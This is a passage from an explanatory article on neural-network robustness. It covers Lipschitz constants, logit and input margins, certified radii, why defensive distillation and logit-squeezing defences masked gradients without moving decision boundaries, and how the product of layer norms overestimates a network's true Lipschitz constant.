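# Lipschitz constants, margins and the sensitivity of trained neural networks

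## Lipschitz constants, margins and the inequality that joins them

A neural-network classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Deep networks that score well on ordinary test images can still change their answer when someone alters an image too slightly for a person to notice. Two quantities affect how easily this happens, the network's Lipschitz constant and its margin. The Lipschitz constant is the most the network's output can change per unit of change in its input. The margin can mean either the gap between the highest and second-highest class scores or the distance from the input to the nearest point where the prediction changes. An inequality connects the two quantities. If the Lipschitz constant is small and the gap between the scores is large, no small change to the input can alter the prediction.

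The inequality is a theorem, but how much it explains about trained networks is far less settled, partly because their Lipschitz constants are hard to compute and partly because the inequality gives a bound in only one direction.

### Classifiers, adversarial examples and norms

The input is a vector x of d numbers, one per pixel in a grey image, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The network computes a vector F(x) of K scores, called logits, one per class. The class with the highest logit is the prediction. Most networks then apply a softmax, which turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one and that people read as probabilities. The softmax preserves the order of the logits and therefore the prediction, so the analysis can use the logits alone.

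Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial example" for a correctly classified image plus a tiny perturbation that makes the network misclassify it. They searched for the shortest perturbation that would move an image into a chosen wrong class while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. The exact problem is hard, so they used a standard optimiser to solve it approximately, and they found such a perturbation for every sample they tried on every network they studied. One small network for handwritten digits had a test error of 1.64%, but perturbations averaging 0.058 per pixel (as a root mean square) reduced its accuracy on its training images to zero. Random noise did far less damage. With noise of standard deviation 1, the digits were hardly readable to a person, yet a classifier still got about half of them right. The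 quantities in this field all concern the worst direction, which is very different from a typical one.

Whether a perturbation δ is small depends on the norm, the rule used to measure its length. The ℓ2 norm, ‖δ‖₂, is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest absolute change to any single coordinate. The ℓ1 norm, ‖δ‖₁, is the sum of the absolute changes. Adding 0.1 to each of the 784 pixels of a digit image gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 2.8, an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1 and an ℓ1 norm of 78.4.

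Each norm on perturbations has a corresponding dual norm on gradients. Suppose a score is a linear function of the input with gradient g, so a perturbation δ changes it by ⟨g, δ⟩. If the ℓ2 norm of δ is at most ε, an attacker increases the score most by moving along g, which raises it by ε‖g‖₂. If the ℓ∞ norm is at most ε, the attacker does best by shifting each coordinate by ε in the direction given by the sign of its derivative, which raises the score by ε‖g‖₁. So ℓ2 is its own dual, and the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1. In general, Hölder's inequality gives |⟨g, δ⟩| ≤ ‖g‖_q ‖δ‖_p whenever 1/p + 1/q = 1. Distances from here on are Euclidean unless another norm is given.

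### Global and local constants

The condition goes back to the nineteenth-century mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz, who first wrote it down in a study of Fourier series, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, recount. For a network it reads

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖₂ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖₂ for every pair of inputs x and x′.

The smallest L that satisfies this is the global Lipschitz constant. A local Lipschitz constant is the smallest L that works within a stated neighbourhood, such as all points within distance R of a particular image. It is never larger than the global constant and can be much smaller. The condition applies to the logits. The predicted class jumps at a boundary, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant unless the classifier gives every input the same answer.

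The Lipschitz constant can also be expressed in terms of derivatives. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of every logit with respect to every input coordinate, and its operator norm (the Jacobian norm) is the fastest rate at which the logits can change as the input takes an infinitesimal step from x. For a differentiable function with a single output on a convex region, the Lipschitz constant is exactly the largest gradient norm anywhere in the region. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a review by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), restates this standard result. The Jacobian norm at one image is only a lower bound on the local constant around it, because the slope may be much steeper a short step away.

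For a linear layer, x ↦ Wx + b, the Jacobian is W at every point. The layer's Lipschitz constant is therefore the spectral norm of W, its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. The offset b does not affect the constant because it cancels when one output is subtracted from another.

### The guarantee and its proof

Let c be the predicted class at x. The logit margin is the lead of that class over its closest rival:

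M(x) = F_c(x) − max over j ≠ c of F_j(x).

In training, where the true class is known, the usual definition of the output margin replaces c with the true class, so a wrong prediction has a negative margin. The input margin is the distance from x to the nearest point where the prediction changes. A single pass through the network gives the output margin, but finding the input margin requires a search over all directions. An attack that finds an adversarial example at distance 0.5 shows only that the input margin is at most 0.5. The Lipschitz constant gives a lower bound on the input margin.

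Take any perturbation δ and let v = F(x + δ) − F(x) be the resulting movement of the logits. By the definition of L, the length of v is at most L‖δ‖₂. The lead of class c over some rival j changes by v_c − v_j, which is the inner product of v with a vector that has +1 in position c, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √(1² + 1²) = √2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which is Hölder's inequality for ℓ2, the lead can therefore shrink by at most √2 · L‖δ‖₂. It was at least M(x) to begin with, so after the perturbation it is at least

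M(x) − √2 · L‖δ‖₂,

and this stays positive as long as ‖δ‖₂ < M(x)/(√2·L). The same argument covers every rival j at once, since M(x) is the smallest of the leads. Hence

input margin ≥ M(x)/(√2·L).

The factor √2 arises because two logits can move at the same time. When the logit vector moves a distance s, the gap between the top logit and the runner-up shrinks most if the top logit falls by s/√2 and the runner-up rises by s/√2, which reduces the gap by √2·s. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama stated the guarantee in this form in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018), and Luo and colleagues proved a version for any ℓp norm, with 2^(1−1/p) in place of √2.

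*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the argument with a graph of class c's lead over one rival against the position of the input. If the slope never exceeds some value, the graph must lie inside a double cone that opens out from the starting point, so the lead cannot reach zero before the lower edge of the cone does. The graph usually falls more slowly than this edge, so the true boundary is usually further away than the guaranteed radius. The two distances are equal only if the lead falls at the maximum rate all the way to the boundary. Brau and colleagues describe classifiers designed to have this property, whose score near the boundary equals the distance to it.

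Any distance that such a proof supplies is a certified radius. The proof guarantees that the prediction stays the same within that radius, but not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that a network that is confidently wrong about an image stays wrong throughout the certified ball.

Treating the last layer separately can tighten the bound slightly. Most networks end in a linear layer with one row of weights w_j for each class j. Tsuzuku and colleagues use the Lipschitz constant L_sub of everything before that layer to show that class c's lead over class j changes by at most L_sub · ‖w_c − w_j‖₂ per unit of input change. This bound is at most √2 times L_sub times the spectral norm of the last layer, and it is smaller when the two classes have similar weights.

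### Rescaling the logits

Suppose a network has a logit margin of 3 at some image and a global Lipschitz constant of 10. The certified radius is 3/(1.414 × 10), or about 0.21. Multiplying the last layer's weights and offsets by 10 multiplies all the logits by 10, so the margin becomes 30 and the Lipschitz constant 100. The radius is still 0.21. The order of the logits does not change on any input, so the predictions do not change either. The two networks therefore have the same adversarial examples, at the same distances.

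Only the ratio of the margin to the Lipschitz constant gives information about distances in the input space, so a network with a Lipschitz constant of 100 is not necessarily fragile, and one with a logit margin of 30 is not necessarily safe. Softmax probabilities don't measure these distances either. With two classes, a margin of 3 gives the winning class a probability of about 95%, and a margin of 30 gives it a probability that differs from 1 only in the fourteenth decimal place, even when the two classifiers are equally easy to fool.

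A second manipulation changes even the ratio. Adding the same function of the input to every logit, say 100 times the value of the first pixel, leaves the differences between logits unchanged, and therefore also the predictions, the logit margins and the input margins. But with ten classes the logit vector now moves by about 316 for each unit of change in that pixel, so the Lipschitz constant rises above 300 and the certified radius drops from 0.21 to less than 0.01. The classifier is no more vulnerable than before. The certified radius shrinks because the Lipschitz constant of the whole logit vector includes movement shared by all the classes, which cannot change which class has the largest logit.

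### The local guarantee from logit differences

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, avoided this problem by working with differences of logits from the start, and they needed a bound only near the input in question. Their theorem holds for any ℓp norm with dual norm ℓq. It says that the prediction at x cannot change under any perturbation with

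‖δ‖_p ≤ max over R > 0 of min { R, min over j ≠ c of (F_c(x) − F_j(x)) / G_j(R) },

where G_j(R) is the largest value of ‖∇F_c(y) − ∇F_j(y)‖_q over all points y within distance R of x.

The proof follows the straight line from x to x + δ. The change in the lead of c over j is the integral of its slope along that line. Hölder's inequality bounds the slope by the dual norm of the gradient difference times the length of δ, and the largest gradient difference in the ball bounds the integral. This bound holds only inside the ball, so the guarantee cannot extend beyond R, and the minimum therefore includes R. A larger ball allows a longer guarantee but may contain larger gradient differences, so the theorem uses the R that gives the largest guarantee. The bound has no factor of √2 because G_j is already defined for the difference of the two logits.

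For the earlier network with margin 3 and L = 10, the global constant implies only that the gradient differences never exceed 14.1. If they stay below 2 everywhere within distance 1 of the image, choosing R = 1 certifies a radius of 1, nearly five times the radius from the global constant. Hein and Andriushchenko argue that a good classifier should be expected to behave this way, since its output would ideally be almost constant over large regions, with sharp transitions between classes. The global constant then reflects only the transitions, however far they are from the data. For a linear classifier, the gradients are the same everywhere, and the theorem gives the exact distance to the boundary.

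They compared the two kinds of guarantee on networks with one hidden layer. On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, the global guarantee averaged 69% of the local one for a network trained without regularisation. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it averaged 22% without regularisation and 13% with dropout (randomly switching off units during training), a nearly eightfold gap. They inferred that global constants would be too coarse to be useful for deep networks. Brau and colleagues still judge the usual, easily computed estimate of the global constant overly pessimistic for ordinary networks. But they also survey a decade of work on deep networks built to have a small, known constant, for which computing the global guarantee takes one forward pass.

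The original theorem required differentiable logits, which excludes networks with the common ReLU activation max(0, u) because it is not differentiable at zero. Weng and colleagues extended the theorem to these networks by replacing gradients with one-sided directional derivatives. In practice, G_j(R) is hard to compute because it is a maximum over a ball in hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Hein and Andriushchenko derived a computable upper bound for networks with one hidden layer and noted that the computation their technique requires grows rapidly with further layers.

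### The layer norms of AlexNet

Szegedy and colleagues, who introduced the term "adversarial examples", also linked them to Lipschitz constants. After finding their perturbations, they asked how much a small change in the input could grow by the time it reached the output. A network is a chain of layers, each acting on the output of the one before. If layer k can stretch a difference by at most a factor of L_k, the whole network can stretch it by at most L_1 · L_2 · … · L_K, which is called the product bound.

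Each factor is easy to bound. Neither a ReLU nor max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each patch of an image, increases the distance between two vectors, so only the spectral norm of the layer's weights is left to compute. For a fully connected layer, this is the largest singular value of the weight matrix. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position, so a Fourier transform splits it into one small matrix per spatial frequency, and the layer's norm is the largest spectral norm among those matrices.

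Szegedy and colleagues applied this to AlexNet, the 2012 network that sorts photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 classes. Its five convolutional layers had upper bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11, and its three fully connected layers had upper bounds of 3.12, 4 and 4. They remarked that instability could arise as early as the first layer, because every bound is above 1. The product of the eight bounds is roughly 790,000. With a constant that large, the guarantee gives a certified radius of less than 0.00001 for a logit margin of 10.

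A radius this small certifies next to nothing, but it is no evidence that the boundary is close. Szegedy and colleagues noted that they had computed upper bounds, and that "large bounds do not automatically translate into existence of adversarial examples", whereas small bounds do rule them out. If one layer stretches one direction tenfold and shrinks another to a tenth, for example, and the next layer does the reverse, the product bound is 100, even though the two layers together leave every vector's length unchanged. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), which also analyses AlexNet, gives two reasons why analytical bounds exceed measured sensitivity. Successive layers can be mismatched in this way, and ReLUs and pooling tend to shrink distances.

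Szegedy and colleagues also acknowledged that the layer norms did not explain why the same perturbation often fools networks with different architectures or training data. They suggested penalising each layer's bound during training. Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, later computed local bounds for AlexNet that were tighter than the global ones, and used them to derive the largest lower bounds then known on the smallest adversarial perturbation for that network.

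## Why a large logit margin need not mean a distant boundary

A large logit margin does not show that the decision boundary is far away. Brau and colleagues plot the logit margin around one CIFAR-10 photograph for two classifiers. ResNet-56, a standard 56-layer network, has a logit margin of 10.2 at the photograph, enough to give the winning class a probability above 99.9%. The margin drops to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The second classifier's layers keep its global Lipschitz constant at or below 1, and its certified radius at the same photograph is about 0.24, which requires a logit margin of only 0.24 × √2, or about 0.34. The second network therefore has about a thirtieth of the logit margin, yet its prediction provably stays the same out to more than three times the distance at which ResNet-56 changes its answer.

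This example is a single photograph, but between 2015 and 2018 researchers proposed several defences that changed the size of the logits, and tests of them measured the effect on the boundary.

### Defensive distillation

Distillation began as a way to compress networks, by training a small network to reproduce the class probabilities of a large one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, turned it into a defence by giving both networks the same architecture. Their method uses a softmax with a temperature T, which divides every logit z_i before the usual calculation:

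p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T).

T = 1 gives the ordinary softmax, and higher temperatures make the probabilities more even. Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train a first network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
2. Run this network on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities as "soft labels". A badly written 7 might receive 0.6 for the class 7 and 0.4 for the class 1.
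3. Train a second network on the soft labels, again at temperature T.
4. Set the second network's temperature to 1 and deploy it.

Papernot and colleagues expected the second network to be smoother. If the logits stay fixed, every derivative of the softmax probabilities contains a factor of 1/T, so a high temperature makes the probabilities less sensitive to the input. But this argument applies at temperature T, and the deployed network runs at temperature 1. Their intuition was that the trained weights would keep the network less sensitive even after the temperature changed. They left a formal analysis to future work.

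Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that a network whose training loss depends on its logits z only through z/T will learn to make them about T times larger. In their digit classifiers, the ℓ1 norm of the logits averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100, an 83-fold increase.

The fourth step removes the division by T. In the earlier two-class example, a logit margin of 3 gave a winning probability p of about 0.953, which changes with the margin at the rate p(1 − p), or about 0.045. A distilled version of that network, with logits 100 times larger, has a margin of 300. At T = 100 its probabilities are the same as before, but at T = 1 the losing class has a probability of e^(−300), about 5 × 10^(−131), and the rate of change is about the same. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic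 can represent is about 10^(−45), so the computer stores zero. An attack that uses the gradient of the winning probability, or of a loss computed from it, therefore has no direction to follow. But dividing all the logits by 100 restores the first network exactly, so the two networks have the same boundary.

Papernot and colleagues tested the defence with an attack that picks out influential pixels and sets them to an extreme value, stopping after 112 changes. They took 100 images from each dataset and tried to make the network assign each image to each of the nine wrong classes. Distillation at temperature T = 100 reduced the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on unmodified images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. On MNIST, the protection grew with the temperature, and the attack succeeded 24.67% of the time at T =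 5 and 1.34% at T = 20.

They also measured the gradients the attack uses. The average gradient was smaller than 10^(−40) on 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at T = 100, compared with 8 images without distillation. A saturated softmax produces gradients this small wherever the boundary lies, but they interpreted the result as a large reduction in sensitivity. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) then reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also worked against the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that raises the loss.

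### Attacks computed from the logits

Carlini and Wagner repaired the pixel attack by dividing the logits by T before the softmax and making two smaller changes. The repaired attack produced the chosen wrong class on 96.4% of images against a distilled MNIST network with T = 100, changing about 36 pixels on average. Against an undistilled network, it succeeded on 86% of images and changed 45 pixels on average. They noted that the comparison was not entirely fair because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks.

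Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), dispensed with the softmax. To push an image into a target class t, the attack reduces the quantity

f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of F_i(x′) − F_t(x′), 0 ),

where F_i is the logit of class i. This is the amount by which the best other class leads class t, and it reaches zero when t catches up. The attack minimises the size of the perturbation plus c·f and searches for the smallest weight c that works. While t is behind, the gradient of f is simply the difference between two logit gradients, so it does not vanish when the lead is large. If all the logits grow by a factor of 100, f grows by the same factor, and a value of c one hundredth as large gives the same problem as before.

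This attack succeeded every time against distilled networks. With randomly chosen target classes, the mean ℓ2 distance to an adversarial example on MNIST was 2.2 for the distilled network and 1.76 for an undistilled one. On CIFAR-10, the distances were 0.60 and 0.33. The CIFAR-10 distance nearly doubled, so distillation may have moved that boundary somewhat, but the change is far smaller than the growth in the logits. Retraining the MNIST network at temperatures from 1 to 100 showed almost no correlation between temperature and distance (−0.05).

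An attack on the logits also has to compare the relevant ones. One version of the pixel attack already used logits, but it summed the logit changes of all the classes other than the target. It would reject a pixel that raised the target's logit by 10 if the same pixel raised the logit of a very unlikely class by 15. Distillation magnifies these irrelevant changes along with all the others, so this version failed too. Dividing the logits by T did not make the fast gradient sign method work either, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

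They also confirmed that the boundary was near without using the distilled network's gradients. They attacked an undefended MNIST network and pushed each image past its boundary until the wrong class led by a chosen number of logits. With a lead of 40, all of these images also fooled the distilled network. Fooling a second ordinary network took a lead of only about 20, so distillation did make transfer somewhat harder.

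Researchers call this kind of failure gradient masking, where the defence deprives attacks of useful gradients but does not remove the adversarial examples. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) proposes a revised version of the defence. It acknowledges that attackers can evade the original version and discusses that version's link to gradient masking.

### Logit pairing, logit squeezing and label smoothing

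Defensive distillation made the logits larger, while some later methods made them smaller or more alike. Some of these later methods also appeared to make networks robust, but tests with stronger attacks did not bear this out.

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added a penalty to adversarial training, in which a network trains on inputs perturbed within a fixed budget to raise the loss as much as possible. The penalty is on the difference between the logits of an image and those of its adversarial version. They also tried clean logit pairing, which penalises the difference between the logits of two randomly chosen unmodified images. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, explains that the two images need not belong to the same class and that the aim was to study pairing without adversarial training. Clean pairing did unexpectedly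 well, which led to logit squeezing, a penalty on the size of the logits. Clean pairing has a similar effect, because two images that are classified differently can have nearly equal logit vectors only if their margins are small.

On ImageNet, Kannan and colleagues reported that adversarial logit pairing raised accuracy under a projected gradient descent (PGD) attack from 1.5% to 27.9%. PGD takes repeated gradient steps and returns to the permitted region whenever a step leaves it. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) re-examined all three methods in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. They found that clean pairing and squeezing made the attack's optimisation problem harder without making the network robust. Adversarial pairing could help, especially in combination with adversarial training, but much less than the original results suggested. They also warned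 that PGD results depend heavily on the attack's parameters.

Numerical underflow is an unlikely explanation here, because these penalties keep the logits small. Mosbach and colleagues found a problem with the optimisation itself, in which a gradient can lead the attack to a poor solution even when it does not underflow.

Label smoothing also limits the logits, through the training target. The target probability for the true class might be 0.9 instead of 1, with the remaining 0.1 spread evenly over the other nine classes. The loss is then lowest when the true class's logit exceeds each of the others by ln(0.9/0.0111), or about 4.4. With a target of 0.99, that margin is about 6.8. Whoever trains the network sets these margins without reference to where the images lie, so a small logit range is no better a guide to the distance to the boundary than a large one. *Constraining Logits by Bounded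 Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) cites experiments by Summers and Dinneen in which label smoothing gave the logits a small range, much as squeezing does.

Later evaluations therefore tend to use attack losses that do not depend on the scale of the logits. One such loss divides the lead of the correct class by another difference between logits of the same image. Multiplying all the logits by 100 then scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the loss and its gradient stay the same. This deals with underflow, but it cannot guarantee that an attack finds the best perturbation, so the number and size of the attack's steps still matter.

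### Ranking inputs within one network

All of these examples compare logit margins between networks. Within one network, all inputs share the same logit scale, so the logit margin might still show which inputs lie closer to the boundary. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) calls a network margin-consistent if its logit margins and input margins put all inputs in the same order. Multiplying the logits by 100 preserves this property because it changes neither order.

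An input is vulnerable if its input margin is at most ε. A theorem states that a network is margin-consistent if and only if, for every ε, some threshold λ on the logit margin separates the vulnerable inputs in any finite set from the rest. Margin consistency is therefore necessary and sufficient for detecting vulnerable inputs from their logit margins.

For one direction, let λ be the logit margin of the vulnerable image furthest from the boundary in a margin-consistent network. The other vulnerable images are no further from the boundary, so their logit margins are at most λ. The remaining images are further away, so their logit margins exceed λ. For the other direction, suppose the network orders two images wrongly. Image A is 0.02 from the boundary and has a logit margin of 5, while image B is 0.05 away and has a logit margin of 3. For ε = 0.02, the threshold should flag only A, but any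 threshold high enough to flag A also flags B.

A Lipschitz bound limits how large the logit margin can be at a given distance from the boundary, but not how small, so the image with the larger margin can still be closer to the boundary. Suppose the bound allows the logit margin to fall by at most 300 per unit of distance, and images A and B are 0.02 and 0.05 from the boundary. The logit margin can then be at most 6 for A and 15 for B, and margins of 5 for A and 3 for B satisfy both limits. Guaranteeing the correct order would also require a lower limit. If the logit margin were always at least 150 times the distance, it would correctly order any two images whose distances differed by more than a factor of two.

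Whether a trained network's logit margins rank inputs in the same order as their input margins is therefore an empirical question. Ngnawé and colleagues tested 32 networks that classify CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Most of the networks came from RobustBench, a public collection of adversarially trained models. The researchers estimated the ℓ∞ input margin of each of the 10,000 test images with an attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation. They then compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of image pairs that both margins rank the same way minus the share they rank in opposite ways.

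For 30 of the 32 networks, τ was between 0.68 and 0.85, so the two margins ordered roughly 84% to 92% of pairs the same way. The two exceptions, with τ of 0.28 and 0.43, were trained directly for larger input margins. Networks trained for ℓ2 perturbations and networks trained on ImageNet had τ between 0.63 and 0.80.

These correlations make the logit margin a useful but imperfect way to detect vulnerable images. Ngnawé and colleagues set ε at 8/255, a standard budget for these datasets, and chose a threshold for each network that caught 95% of the vulnerable images. The threshold also flagged between 12% and 33% of the images that were not vulnerable in the 30 more consistent networks, and about 83% in the two exceptions.

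The thresholds differed widely between networks. Two CIFAR-10 classifiers with the same 18-layer architecture, trained by different adversarial methods, needed thresholds of 11.04 and 1.20 for the same ε. An image with a logit margin of 5 would be flagged as vulnerable in the first network but not in the second. So anyone using the logit margin this way must first attack some images to calibrate the threshold. Ngnawé and colleagues found that 500 images were enough to closely estimate the robust accuracy (the share of images still classified correctly under attack) of the more consistent networks.

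A network can also rank inputs well without being robust. One CIFAR-100 model had a τ of 0.83 but a robust accuracy of only 19%, while the exception with a τ of 0.43 had a robust accuracy of 64%. The results do not cover ordinary networks such as the ResNet-56 above, which Ngnawé and colleagues excluded because almost every input to such a network is vulnerable, leaving little to detect. They also left open how well the ranking holds for inputs designed to defeat it. The adversarial examples in their tests were close to the boundary and had small logit margins, but an attacker could push an input further past it, as Carlini and Wagner did in their transfer experiment.

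Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that the correlations are high because the layers before the last one preserve distances, up to a common factor, in the directions that lead to the boundary. This would provide the lower limit that a Lipschitz bound lacks. In the networks they examined, the input margin correlated with the distance between an image and its nearest adversarial example in the last hidden layer, and that distance correlated with the logit margin. Both correlations are consistent with the hypothesis but don't prove it. The last layer seems to matter little, since replacing the logit margin with the exact distance to the boundary in the hidden layer changed τ by at most 0.04.

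In the two exceptions, the hidden layer contained information about distance that the logit margin did not reflect. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small additional network on 5,000 training images to predict input margins from the hidden-layer values. Using its predictions raised τ from 0.28 to 0.57 for one model and from 0.43 to 0.62 for the other.

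## How far the product of layer norms overestimates

Inputs can be ranked without knowing the network's Lipschitz constant, but computing a certified radius requires a value for it. For a large network, the easiest value to get is the product of the layer norms, which was about 790,000 for AlexNet. This product is always a valid upper bound, but it can be far too high. It was 2.7 times too high in one toy example, and about 40 orders of magnitude above the steepest slope measured in a 50-layer image classifier.

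### What the chain rule loses

Take a network with m weight matrices and a layer of ReLUs between each matrix and the next. At a given input x, every ReLU either passes its value on unchanged or outputs zero, so its derivative is 1 or 0. The derivatives of a whole layer of ReLUs form a diagonal matrix D_k(x) of ones and zeros. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of the network is

J(x) = W_m · D_{m−1}(x) · W_{m−1} · … · D_1(x) · W_1.

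A product of matrices cannot stretch a vector by more than the product of their spectral norms, and no D_k(x) has a norm above 1. Hence

‖J(x)‖ ≤ ‖W_m‖ · ‖W_{m−1}‖ · … · ‖W_1‖.

The right-hand side does not depend on x, so it bounds the Jacobian norm everywhere, and therefore the global Lipschitz constant. Luo and colleagues state the same bound for convolutional layers and for any activation function whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1.

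The bound is exact only if a single input direction gets the maximum stretch in every layer, which requires the direction that each layer stretches most to be the one to which the next layer is most sensitive. The earlier example of two layers that undo each other, diag(10, 0.1) followed by diag(0.1, 10), has a product bound of 100 and a true constant of 1. The true constant is still 1 with a layer of ReLUs between them, because the Jacobian is then D_1(x).

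The ReLUs are a second source of overestimation. The function ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x|, which has Lipschitz constant 1. As a network, it has a first layer with weights 1 and −1 and a second layer with weights 1 and 1. Both layers have norm √2, so the product bound is 2. A slope of 2 would require the outputs of both units to rise or fall together, but at most one unit is active at any x.

If the activation function is the absolute value instead of the ReLU, the same weights compute |x| + |−x| = 2|x|, and the product bound is exact. The product bound has to hold for every activation function with slopes between −1 and 1, but the slopes of a ReLU lie between 0 and 1. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, attribute much of the overestimate to this difference. Algorithms that compute tighter bounds use the narrower range.

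The norm of the product of a ReLU network's weight matrices, ignoring the ReLUs, can exceed the network's Lipschitz constant, so it is not a valid lower bound. For example, the function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, which has slope 1, but multiplying its weight matrices gives 2. Zhou and Schoellig (2019), in *An Analysis of the Expressiveness of Deep Neural Network Architectures*, use this norm as a lower bound for networks with any of the common activation functions, including ReLU.

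Residual connections also loosen the product bound. A residual block adds its input x to the output g(x) of a few layers. By the triangle inequality, the block's Lipschitz constant is at most 1 plus that of g. If g has constant 1 in each of fifty blocks, the product bound is 2^50, or about 10^15. A block reaches the factor of 2 only if a change in x changes g(x) in the same direction. If g(x) = −ReLU(x) in every block, each block computes min(x, 0), and fifty in a row compute the same function, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

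### Width and depth in random networks

These examples are hand-made, but large gaps also appear in randomly initialized networks. In *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks*, Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023) proved that a random ReLU network with d inputs, one hidden layer of N units and one output very likely has a Lipschitz constant within fixed factors of √d, whatever N is. The product bound grows with N, because the last layer's weights form a random vector with norm about √N. For 784 inputs and 65,536 hidden units, the product bound is about 400, while √d is 28.

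The gap arises because the last layer's weights are mostly misaligned with the signal reaching that layer. For a fixed pattern of active units, the signal can vary in only d of N directions, and a random weight vector of length √N has a component of only about √d along them. The rest of the vector's length raises the product bound without affecting the output. Geuchen and colleagues' theorem also covers the worst input, where the pattern of active units is least favourable.

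The overestimate compounds with depth. By a standard result that Zhou and Schoellig use, an n × n matrix of independent Gaussian weights with standard deviation s has an expected spectral norm of at most 2s√n, and the norm is close to this bound for large n. A common initialisation sets s to √(2/n) so that each layer of weights and ReLUs preserves the average squared length of a signal. Each layer then has a spectral norm of about 2.8, and fifty layers give a product of about 4 × 10^22, although the length of a typical signal stays about the same. The Lipschitz constant itself may account for some of this growth, since it depends on the worst direction rather than the typical one. Geuchen and colleagues' upper and lower bounds on the constant for deep networks differ by a factor that grows exponentially with depth, so their theorems do not determine how much of the growth it accounts for.

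### Computing the norm of one layer

The product bound needs the spectral norm of each layer's weight matrix W. The standard method, power iteration, starts with a random unit vector u, multiplies it by W and then by the transpose of W, rescales it to length one and repeats. The vector u gradually turns towards the direction that W stretches most, and the length of Wu is the estimate. This estimate cannot be too high, because the spectral norm is the maximum length of Wu over all unit vectors u. It can stay too low for many iterations if the two largest singular values are nearly equal.

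Gram iteration approaches the norm from the other side. Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, replace W with WᵀW, then treat the result in the same way, and so on. Each replacement squares the singular values. After t replacements, they take the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, and then its 2^t-th root. With p = 2^(t+1), the result is

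(σ_1^p + σ_2^p + …)^(1/p).

The sum includes the term for the largest singular value, σ_1, and no term is negative, so the result is never below σ_1. As p grows, the largest term dominates and the result approaches σ_1.

The matrix diag(2, 1) has norm 2. Starting from a vector with equal entries, power iteration gives 1.581, 1.955 and 1.997 as its first three estimates, while Gram iteration gives 2.236, 2.031 and 2.001. In Delattre and colleagues' test on larger matrices, Gram iteration reached the limit of numerical precision in fewer than 12 steps, while power iteration had not converged after 2,000. However, Gram iteration forms and stores the matrix products, whereas power iteration only applies the layer and its transpose.

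A certificate is safe only if it uses upper bounds on the layer norms. If each of fifty layer norms is underestimated by 1%, their product is about 40% too low, which makes the certified radius too large.

The matrix of a convolutional layer can be very large. For a layer that takes 64 channels of 56 × 56 values to 64 channels of the same size, it has about 40 billion entries. The Fourier transform mentioned earlier splits this matrix into 3,136 matrices of size 64 × 64, which Gram iteration can process in parallel. But the split is exact only if the image wraps around at its edges, and most networks pad the image with zeros instead. Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024), in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings*, handle zero padding by repeatedly convolving the filters with themselves, which again gives an upper bound that converges to the norm.

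A popular shortcut estimates the norm of a convolutional layer by arranging the filter weights in a matrix with one row per output channel and taking the norm of that matrix. The estimate can be too low. A 3 × 3 filter of nine ones has a reshaped norm of 3, but it multiplies a uniform image by 9. The estimate is never too high, because an image that is blank except for one patch can already be amplified by the reshaped norm at a single output position. Multiplying the reshaped norm by the square root of the number of filter positions, here √9 = 3, gives a valid upper bound. *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (2024) builds on a bound of this kind, which has the advantage of not depending on the size of the image.

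### Bracketing the constant of trained networks

Computing each layer's norm precisely does not reduce the losses between layers. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, examined how large these losses are in networks trained without a Lipschitz penalty. Computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, so they bounded it above by the product of the layer norms and below by the largest Jacobian norm at any training input.

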